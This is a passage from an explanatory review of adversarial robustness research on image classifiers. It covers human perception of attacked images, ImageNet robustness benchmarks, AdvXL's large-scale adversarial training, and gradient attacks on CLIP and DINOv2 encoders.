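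Removing the 727 pictures raises the network's score by almost six points, because the network had failed on all of them. The average person's score also rises by six points, so the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points.

The human score rises almost automatically because the rule removes pictures that people couldn't read. The average person had recognised only about 100 of the 727 removed pictures, not many more than the 73 expected from guessing among ten classes. People still misclassified about 17% of the 1,902 remaining pictures, and those errors account for the last 3.5 points. Many of the misclassified pictures are probably hard photographs that the raters also misread when clean.

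The rescored test set is not suitable for ranking other networks, because the removed pictures all defeated the WideResNet-94-16, and a rival may have withstood the attack on some of them. If a rival also scored 73.71% on the full set but failed equally often on the removed pictures and the others, its score would stay at 73.71% while the WideResNet-94-16's rose to 79.49%. For a fair ranking, people would need to check the attacked pictures of every network on the leaderboard, which would be slow and expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer an attack that produces only valid pictures, but they don't have a method for this.

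In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised most images as altered once the perturbation budget reached 4/255, and more than 80% at 8/255. The paper concludes that attacks at 8/255 may be too obvious to count as successful. However, a visible attack isn't necessarily invalid, because a viewer can notice the noise and still recognise the object.

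### Earlier experiments with people

Before the CIFAR-10 study, researchers had mostly tested people on larger photographs. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made pictures that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image towards the edges, as the eye does. They could change each colour value by up to 32 levels, four times the CIFAR-10 limit. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

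Any added noise makes a picture harder to read, so Elsayed and colleagues included a control with the same perturbation turned upside down. This flipped version changed the answers of two networks outside the attack on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the original version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People were also affected more by the original version:

| Pair of classes | Participants | Less accurate on attacked than on clean pictures | Less accurate on attacked than on flipped control |
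|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The difference from the flipped control was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40 levels, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than chance in all three groups, so the perturbation carried some information about that class and did not just blur the picture.

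With unlimited time, people generally saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues therefore considered the true class unchanged and thought the people who saw the pictures only briefly had been fooled. By that standard, their pictures were valid adversarial images, unlike the 727 CIFAR-10 images, which people had unlimited time to classify.

All seven researchers later joined the larger team behind Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, which concluded that subtle changes to images influence people as well as networks. This is a weaker claim than saying that people misclassify the images. A network may confidently call an elephant a clock, whereas the team writes that a person might take the changes for a harmless imaging artefact.

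### Robust networks make the most misleading pictures

Elsayed and colleagues attacked networks with no adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared a ResNet-50 with standard training to three versions with adversarial training, at ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to perturb photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and showed the resulting images to 119 online participants for 200 milliseconds each. Participants chose among nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab.

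At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original class when the images were attacked using the network adversarially trained with a limit of 3. Attacks made using the undefended network barely changed people's answers at any budget up to 30. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in a real photograph of the target class within the same budget did not have this effect.

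Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief exposure probably doesn't explain the result. The starting image also mattered little. People still picked the attack's target class 55% of the time when the attack started from arbitrary internet photographs and 70% of the time when it started from pure noise, although the images made from noise weren't convincing for some classes.

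A likely explanation is that a robust network relies on strong patterns, so to change its answer the attacker has to alter features large enough for people to see, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur. The changes then start to resemble the new object. But training for more robustness did not always make the attack on people stronger. Attacks made with the network trained at a limit of 10 were less effective per unit of budget than those made with the network trained at 3.

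A budget of 30 is large enough to change each of a picture's roughly 150,000 colour values by about 20 levels. An ImageNet attack that uses the full 4/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 size of only about 6. With the most effective network, people began to choose the attacker's class more than 10% of the time at a budget of 9. Invalid pictures are therefore probably less common on ImageNet at 4/255 than on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Gaziv and colleagues also found that the perturbation had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as a separately trained robust network.

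If bigger networks and more data make classifiers more robust, the attacked images that still fool them should more often be ones that also mislead people. The original labels would then be less reliable for the images on which classifiers still need to improve. The three people in the CIFAR-10 study judged images from only one network, so this prediction needs a test with networks of different sizes.

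Something similar seems to happen on CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture whose audience looked at images attacked within 8/255. Most people agreed with the network, seeing a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where it showed the sea. This is only an anecdote, and the audience chose from a short list of classes.

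A short list of possible answers can produce agreement between people and a machine. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people reliably anticipate how a machine will label pictures designed to fool it, including collages and television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak, varied a lot between people and pictures, and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and the list of possible answers. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The CIFAR-10 raters chose among all ten classes, which makes this kind of agreement less likely. Gaziv and colleagues' results with the undefended network show that their nine-way task didn't produce agreement by itself.

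### Robust networks still categorise differently from people

People and robust networks respond to some of the same changes but may not draw the same boundaries between classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255. For pairs of networks, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. The search produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, with no time limit, until each picture had ten answers.

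| Network | Weights | AutoAttack accuracy, 4/255 | Agreement with people on pictures made to split it from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the images weren't unreadable. The networks did no better than chance, even on images where all ten people agreed.

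The design forces the average agreement to be 50%, because each picture has only two possible answers and each network in the pair favours one of them, so every human answer agrees with exactly one network. One network could still have agreed with people more often than the others, but none did. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who saw the pictures as one of the networks did, that network reached 85% to 88% agreement. In the real data, the most robust network, Swin-L, had no advantage over a ResNet-101 with less than a quarter of its weights and robust accuracy 20 points lower.

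Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures, which avoids this problem. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen because robust networks disagree about them, so agreement on ordinary photographs is surely higher.

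Among the 17 networks, larger ones tended to be more accurate and more robust, but not to agree more with people. Agreement with people had correlations between −0.31 and 0.15 with network size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, and none was statistically significant. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is no sign of a strong one. Adversarial training only controls a network's answers on images close to its training photographs, and these generated images are further away.

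Robust networks are still closer to people than undefended ones in some respects. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with images on which a robust and an undefended network disagreed. People tended to agree with the robust network.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked the reverse question, whether networks that resemble human vision are harder to attack. They took 144 ImageNet networks and 105 tests from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with recordings from primate brains and with human behaviour, and also measures accuracy on distorted pictures. They then ran AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255, since most undefended networks score close to zero beyond that. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each group's average score explains:

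| Type of test | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

All three relationships are weak and almost disappear at the largest budget. Some individual tests predict robustness better, mainly those that measure how a network responds to texture and whether it identifies objects by shape. Hoak and colleagues see these properties as a promising direction for making networks more robust.

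Training a network to do well on these tests may not make it harder to attack. With 105 tests and three attack budgets there are 315 correlations, and some will look strong by chance. The 144 networks also include both ordinary and adversarially trained ones, and the robust networks have similar scores. A test may therefore predict robustness mostly because adversarial training changes networks' scores on it.

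## Adversarial training on ImageNet with up to a billion images

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted their CIFAR-10 findings tested on ImageNet with vision transformers, but adversarial training takes much more compute there. ImageNet-1K, the standard version, has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and networks usually process each image at 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times the area of a CIFAR-10 image. A convolutional network that processed the larger images in the same way would need about 1,250 times as much compute for one pass through the training set.

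Researchers avoid most of this computation in two ways. Their networks shrink the image in the first layer, so a ViT-B/16 works on 196 patches instead of 50,176 pixels. They also attack each training image with two or three PGD steps, instead of the ten commonly used on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the two datasets is not directly comparable because the usual perturbation budget is half as large on ImageNet.

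### From 29% to 60%

Croce and colleagues publish a list of downloadable models with RobustBench. These are the main steps in its ImageNet section:

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PGD training | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | Wider network | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | Recipe for transformers | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
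| 2023 | Convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-L | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 2023 | 300 epochs, strong augmentation | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |

The 2022 entry is *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal. Researchers normally train transformers on heavily altered pictures, using crops, colour changes and blends of several images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this hurts in adversarial training, so they altered the pictures only lightly. They also raised the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training and penalised large weights more strongly. They trained XCiTs, transformers whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. Robust accuracy rose with size, from 41.78% for the small version to 45.24% for the medium and 47.60% for the large.

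Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed the first layers of the network, called the stem. A vision transformer's stem normally cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector in a single step. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, does the same with smaller patches. Singh and colleagues found that replacing this step with a few small convolutions made both kinds of network more robust, especially against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which they had not used in training.

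Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained the Swin-L, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. Reznik and colleagues report that it was trained for 300 epochs, with stronger augmentation than in the shorter recipe used for the ResNet-101 in their comparison. The stronger augmentation seems to contradict the advice of Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal to keep augmentation light. Longer training may explain the difference, because a network needs more time to learn from heavily altered images.

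The training recipe can matter more than the architecture. An earlier Swin-B on the list, from 2022, scores 38.30%, while the Swin-B of Liu and colleagues scores 56.16%, a gain of almost 18 points for the same kind of network. With good recipes, networks of about 90 million weights score nearly the same whether or not they are transformers:

| Network | Kind | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | Transformer | 56.16% |
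| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | Convolutional | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-B, Liu and colleagues | Convolutional | 55.82% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | Transformer | 54.66% |

RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 pictures, so the top three are within 17 pictures of each other.

Larger networks are also more robust. Liu and colleagues gained 3.4 points with Swin and 2.7 with ConvNeXt by going from the base to the large version, which has about 2.2 times as many weights. That is between two and three points for each doubling of the weights, compared with roughly one on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues gained only 1.6 points from the same step with ConvNeXt, but their large network was probably undertrained, since it trained on 128 million images in total and one of their base networks trained on 320 million.

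The top scores on the list have barely changed since 2023. The leader, a Swin-L trained with MIMIR, scores 59.68%, which is six more images than the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues. MeanSparse, which inflated AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10, lowers the best known accuracy on ImageNet too, from 59.56% to 58.92% for Swin-L. The largest single networks on the list all have about 200 million weights.

### Small pictures first, full-size pictures later

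Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the limits on both size and data, to a billion weights and more than a billion images. Their method, AdvXL, splits training into two stages:

1. Pretraining takes nearly all the images. The pictures are small, 112 by 112 pixels by default, and the attack takes a single PGD step of 4/255.
2. Fine-tuning is short. The pictures are 224 by 224 pixels, and the attack takes three steps.

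With 16-pixel patches, a 112-pixel image has 49 patches and a 224-pixel image has 196, so a pass through the network takes about a quarter as much compute for the smaller image. A one-step attack followed by a weight update takes two forward and backward passes, and a three-step attack followed by an update takes four. Pretraining on 112-pixel images with a one-step attack therefore takes about an eighth as much compute per image as fine-tuning on 224-pixel images with a three-step attack.

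The overall saving depends on the length of pretraining. In the default ImageNet-1K run, the network processes 256 million small images (200 epochs) and then 38.4 million full-size ones (30 epochs). By the same count, the second stage takes slightly more compute than the first. In the largest run, which processes 5.12 billion images in pretraining, the second stage takes less than a tenth of the total compute.

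Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL needs another way to define a wrong answer. The network that learns, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector. A text encoder from an earlier CLIP-style training run turns the caption into a vector of the same length. Wang, Li and colleagues freeze the text encoder, and the image encoder learns to place each picture close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. The loss is the one that CLIP uses:

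L = −(1/2n) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(tᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) ]

Here vᵢ is the vector of picture i, tᵢ is the vector of its caption, n is the number of pairs in the batch, and τ is a learned constant that sets how much small differences count. The first logarithm is large and negative when caption i fits other pictures better than its own, and the second is large and negative when picture i fits other captions better than its own.

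The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises this loss, and the trainer then updates the image encoder on the altered pictures. If a picture's caption is "a fox standing on a rock in the woods", the attack tries to move the picture's vector away from that caption and towards the other captions in the batch. This is otherwise the two-layer problem of Mądry and colleagues, with captions in place of classes. The text encoder never changes, so the captions give the image encoder a fixed target, and training doesn't require a billion labelled pictures.

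### What the shortcuts cost

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the shortcuts on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K. Besides shrinking the pictures, they tried hiding patches, either at random or by keeping one large block. All of these networks also went through full-size fine-tuning. The compute column covers pretraining only, and the last column is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, their usual measure during development:

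| Pretraining pictures | Compute | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| Half of the patches hidden at random | 0.5 | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Three quarters hidden at random | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| One block kept, half hidden | 0.5 | 72.3% | 52.0% |
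| One block kept, three quarters hidden | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |

At the same compute, shrinking the images works better than hiding parts of them, presumably because a small image still shows the whole scene. Using 112-pixel images lowers robust accuracy by two points and cuts pretraining compute by three quarters.

Using more attack steps in pretraining did not improve robustness. With one, two and three steps, robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.8%. The number of steps in fine-tuning mattered more. Going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by two points. Without fine-tuning, the network pretrained at 112 pixels reached only 39.3% robust accuracy, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning on full-size images added 13.2 points. Using the same compute for longer pretraining worked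 much worse.

These tests cover one small network and one dataset, so they don't cover the largest runs. For the ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, which use 14-pixel patches, Wang, Li and colleagues shrank the pretraining pictures to 84 pixels. That leaves 36 patches, the same number as in the 96-pixel test, where the ViT-B/16 lost 4.6 points. A larger network with more training may lose less, but nobody has measured this. They also used two attack steps in pretraining for their final models, although one had been enough for the ViT-B/16.

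Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute as the training they ran. For the ViT-g/14, the patch counts and attack steps they list imply a factor of about nine. By either figure, the full-size run would have needed more than a hundred times the compute of the earlier record.

### Size, data and training time

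Wang, Li and colleagues then varied the network, the dataset and the length of training, both separately and together. Every run included ImageNet-1K. The other datasets were ImageNet-21K, with about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 classes; LAION-400M, with 400 million captioned and only lightly filtered images from the web; and DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion images selected from 12.8 billion candidates.

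| Network | Largest dataset | Pretraining images seen | Compute, 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
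| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 raised robust accuracy by two points, but going from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 lowered it by 0.2. On ImageNet-21K with longer training, the step from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 raised it by 2.2 points. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that larger networks need larger datasets. The 0.2-point loss is too small to show that size hurts, and clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points in the same step, so the safer reading is that ViT-H/14 gained no robustness from three times the compute. The gain on ImageNet-21K may be understated, since ViT-H/14 was pretrained on 84-pixel images and ViT-L/16 on 112-pixel ones.

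Training the ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points for the same total number of images seen, counting repeats. This is the only comparison that changes the data alone. ImageNet-21K has ten times as many different images, but the gain was about half that from using a larger network.

On ImageNet-21K, tripling the number of images seen during training, from 256 million to 789 million, added 2.2 points. On ImageNet-1K, longer training of the ViT-L/16 had brought diminishing gains. More data therefore seems to help partly by making longer training worthwhile, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments with generated images.

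The two web datasets gave the highest scores, but those runs also trained for longer. The ViT-L/16 gained 3.9 points when it trained on LAION-400M and saw 3.2 times as many images. The ViT-H/14 gained 7.7 points when it trained on DataComp-1B and saw 6.5 times as many. If longer training kept adding points at the rate measured on ImageNet-21K, about 1.4 for each doubling, it would account for roughly 2.3 of the 3.9 points and 3.7 of the 7.7, and the web images would account for the other 1.6 and 4.0. This split is rough because the rate comes from a single measurement, but it suggests that DataComp-1B's careful selection of images helped.

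From the first row to the last, compute rises 53-fold and robust accuracy rises by 15.2 points, or nearly nine points per tenfold increase in compute. On CIFAR-10, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points per tenfold increase, and Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts 2.4 points for the next tenfold increase after the current leader. The ImageNet runs had more to gain because they started far from their data limit and faced a smaller perturbation budget. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation, but they didn't fit a scaling law, and eight runs that vary three things at once are too few to show where the gains would level off.

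### Transformers and convolutional networks at a larger scale

Wang, Li and colleagues repeated two of these runs with ConvNeXt and the same two-stage recipe:

| Training data | Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-B | 73.9% | 54.2% |
| With LAION-400M | ViT-L/16 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| With LAION-400M | ConvNeXt-L | 77.9% | 58.5% |

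The convolutional network leads by 1.2 points on the small dataset, and the transformer leads by 3.7 on the large one. Wang, Li and colleagues took this as a reason to use transformers for the largest runs. Part of the reversal probably comes from model size, since a ViT-L/16 has about 300 million weights and a ConvNeXt-L has 198 million, whereas the two base networks are almost equal in size. The group had also chosen the recipe's settings on a ViT.

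Swin transformers, the best networks on RobustBench, did not work with 112-pixel images. They halve the resolution several times, which leaves a 3-by-3 grid of positions, smaller than the 7-by-7 window in which they compute attention. So the best architecture under the older recipe has never been adversarially trained on a billion images, and the result for transformers covers only plain ViTs.

### The 71.0% network

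For their two final models, Wang, Li and colleagues added a third, very short stage with 6.4 million pictures at 336 by 336 pixels. Pretraining for each model used 5.12 billion pictures from DataComp-1B, counting repeats, or about four passes through the dataset. The table compares the two models with the strongest earlier networks under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns are explained below.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
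|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same, tested at 336 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The ViT-g/14 has 1.01 billion weights. Its accuracy is 11.4 points higher than the Swin-L's under attack and five points higher on clean images. Of the images it classifies correctly when clean, the Swin-L still gets 75.5% right under attack, and the ViT-g/14 84.6%. If the ViT-g/14 also got only 75.5% of those images right under attack, its accuracy under attack would be about 63.3%. So clean accuracy accounts for nearly four of the 11.4 points, and greater stability under attack for the rest. In the CIFAR-10 experiments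 of Mądry and colleagues and of Wu, Chen and colleagues, widening a network at a fixed training loss had lowered its stability. Besides being larger, the ViT-g/14 was trained longer and on more data, which probably explains why its stability was higher instead.

Larger images also contributed. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L gains 1.7 points when tested on images 336 pixels wide instead of 224, and the Swin-L has a score only at 224 pixels.

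Going from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 added 1.2 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy. The paper lists the ViT-H/14 at 304 million weights, which is the size of a ViT-L, but its compute figures fit a standard ViT-H/14, which has about 630 million. With that size, the ViT-g/14 has about 1.6 times as many weights, and the 1.2-point gain is in line with the gains from size elsewhere.

Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training the ViT-g/14 took 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 15 times as many as the earlier record. Their figures seem to count only forward passes. Including backward passes, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, gives between 1.5 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹, depending on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. That is about one to two times the 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs used to train the leading CIFAR-10 classifier, although the ViT-g/14 has a billion weights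 and the CIFAR-10 classifier has 366 million. The CIFAR-10 classifier used more compute per weight because of its WideResNet architecture and the ten attack steps in its training.

### Attacks outside the training

AdvXL trains only against ℓ∞ attacks, but Wang, Li and colleagues also tested it with an ℓ2 limit of 2 and an ℓ1 limit of 75, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The ℓ1 limit lets an attack change 75 of the roughly 150,000 colour values in a 224×224-pixel image from 0 to 1. The ViT-g/14 scores 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which is 14.2 and 12.9 points above the best earlier results for networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

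Both comparisons use the ConvNeXt-L tested at 336 pixels, which is fair because image size affects these tests a lot. Moving the same ConvNeXt-L from 224 to 336 pixels raises its ℓ2 accuracy by 9.2 points and its ℓ1 accuracy by 11.6. A larger image has more colour values, but the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets stay the same. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 change of 2 moves each value by 1.3 levels out of 255 at 224 pixels and by 0.9 at 336. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move every value by four levels at any image size. Much of the apparent gain in ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy at higher resolution comes from an easier test, so scores at different resolutions shouldn't be ranked together.

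The remaining gains are large and are the best evidence that AdvXL's networks learned something more general than resistance to one kind of attack. Robustness to ℓ1 attacks is still far below robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ1 attack can change a colour value completely, which the ℓ∞ attacks used in training never do.

### 5,000 pictures

The AutoAttack scores come from the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses. With a sample of that size, a score of 71.0% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, which is too small to cast doubt on an 11-point lead. The 1.2-point difference between the ViT-H/14 and the ViT-g/14 amounts to 60 images, so it is less certain, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more reliable.

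The choice of images can change the same network's score by more than that. Liu and colleagues' Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L score 2.7 and 1.6 points higher under AutoAttack on the random sample of 1,000 validation images that Reznik and colleagues used than on RobustBench's 5,000 images.

The same caution applies to the ViT-H/14, which scored 68.2% under 20-step PGD and 69.8% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The AutoAttack score is for a different, final version of the network, which had a second attack step in pretraining and the extra stage at 336 pixels. These changes seem to have raised accuracy by more than the stronger attack lowered it.

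The research group's code page, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), provides the weights and test scripts for both final networks. The networks are missing from RobustBench's list of downloadable models, which Croce and colleagues describe as slightly shorter than the full leaderboard, so the 71.0% is the group's own measurement. AutoAttack is unlikely to overestimate the robustness of a plain vision transformer, but few people have attacked networks of this size, and an adaptive attack might lower the score somewhat.

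### Work since AdvXL

Progress on ImageNet networks of ordinary size has been slow since 2023. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) added the internal features of a diffusion model as an extra training signal to adversarial training with generated images. This raised a ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.34% to 56.42% and its clean accuracy from 74.40% to 76.30%. The AutoAttack result is 0.6 points above the 55.82% that Liu and colleagues reached with a ConvNeXt-B in 2023. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 scores 15 points higher than Liu and colleagues' network.

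Other groups have extended adversarial pretraining on web data beyond classification. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained CLIP itself on attacked images, using an adversarial version of the loss that matches images with captions. It then attacked images again while training LLaVA, a language model that also takes images, to follow instructions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) used AdvXL's two networks as the image encoders of such language models and compared them with CLIP and adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

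## CLIP and other encoders trained on web images

AdvXL's image encoder was trained on captioned web images altered by adversarial attacks, whereas the original CLIP and most other encoders trained on web images used only unaltered ones. Many systems that answer questions about images now use one of these encoders, so a weakness in the encoder matters beyond image classification.

### Classifying pictures by comparing them with sentences

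CLIP's image encoder φ and text encoder ψ produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, using a matching loss that draws each picture's vector towards its caption's. AdvXL later adapted this loss.

To classify a picture x, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence fits best:

class = the k with the largest cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) )

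Here tₖ is the sentence for class k. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP can classify pictures into a new list of classes without further training, because only the sentences have to change.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier can exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet's photographs. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on that dataset, so its developers at OpenAI had reason to expect it to be robust. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on seven datasets that show the same kinds of object in pictures from other sources. Accuracy normally drops on such datasets, but zero-shot CLIP models reduced the drop by up to 75%.

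Captions don't seem to be the reason OpenAI's CLIP holds up better on changed pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs with ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Both lost about as much accuracy on changed pictures, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The variety of OpenAI's 400 million training pictures is a more likely explanation. This fits the black-box results of Zimmerli and colleagues, in which models trained on captioned web images did well on paintings and sketches.

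### Gradient attacks on CLIP

An attacker can treat CLIP's image-text cosines as the class scores of an ordinary classifier, so PGD and AutoAttack work on CLIP unchanged. In an early experiment, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, the attack typically needed fewer than 100 gradient steps. The altered images also matched sentences that the attack had not used. For example, an aeroplane altered to match "deer" also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The attack had moved the image's vector into the region for deer in general, not just across one class boundary.

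In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks. On unaltered images, CLIP's accuracy was 74.9% on ImageNet and averaged 73.1% on the others. With perturbations of up to 2/255, its accuracy fell to 0.0% on every dataset except a collection of sketches, where it was 0.1%. At 4/255, it was 0.0% on every dataset.

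In a milder test, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) list 64.56% clean and 6.57% robust accuracy for a smaller version, CLIP ViT-B/32, in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*. The attack budget was probably 1/255, the one in their example training command. Because the budgets differ, the two results can't show whether the larger CLIP is less robust.

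### Size and training data

DINOv2, which was trained without captions, is a better test of the effect of size. In the black-box tests of Zimmerli and colleagues, the attack success rate fell steadily as DINOv2 models grew. Larger models lose this advantage under gradient attacks. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), every attack at 3/255 reduced mean average precision (100% for a perfect model) to below 1.6% on the small, base and large versions, which have between about 21 million and 300 million weights.

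The same experiments tested dithering as a defence. Dithering reduces each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which removes many small changes. With three levels per colour, accuracy under the strongest attack that ignored the dithering recovered to 72.0% for the small encoder, 82.8% for the base and 88.9% for the large. Larger encoders are therefore better at recognising coarse, cleaned-up images, but the results are weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who adapts to the dithering. Rounding also leaves the attacker with almost no usable gradient, and RobustBench excludes defences of that kind.

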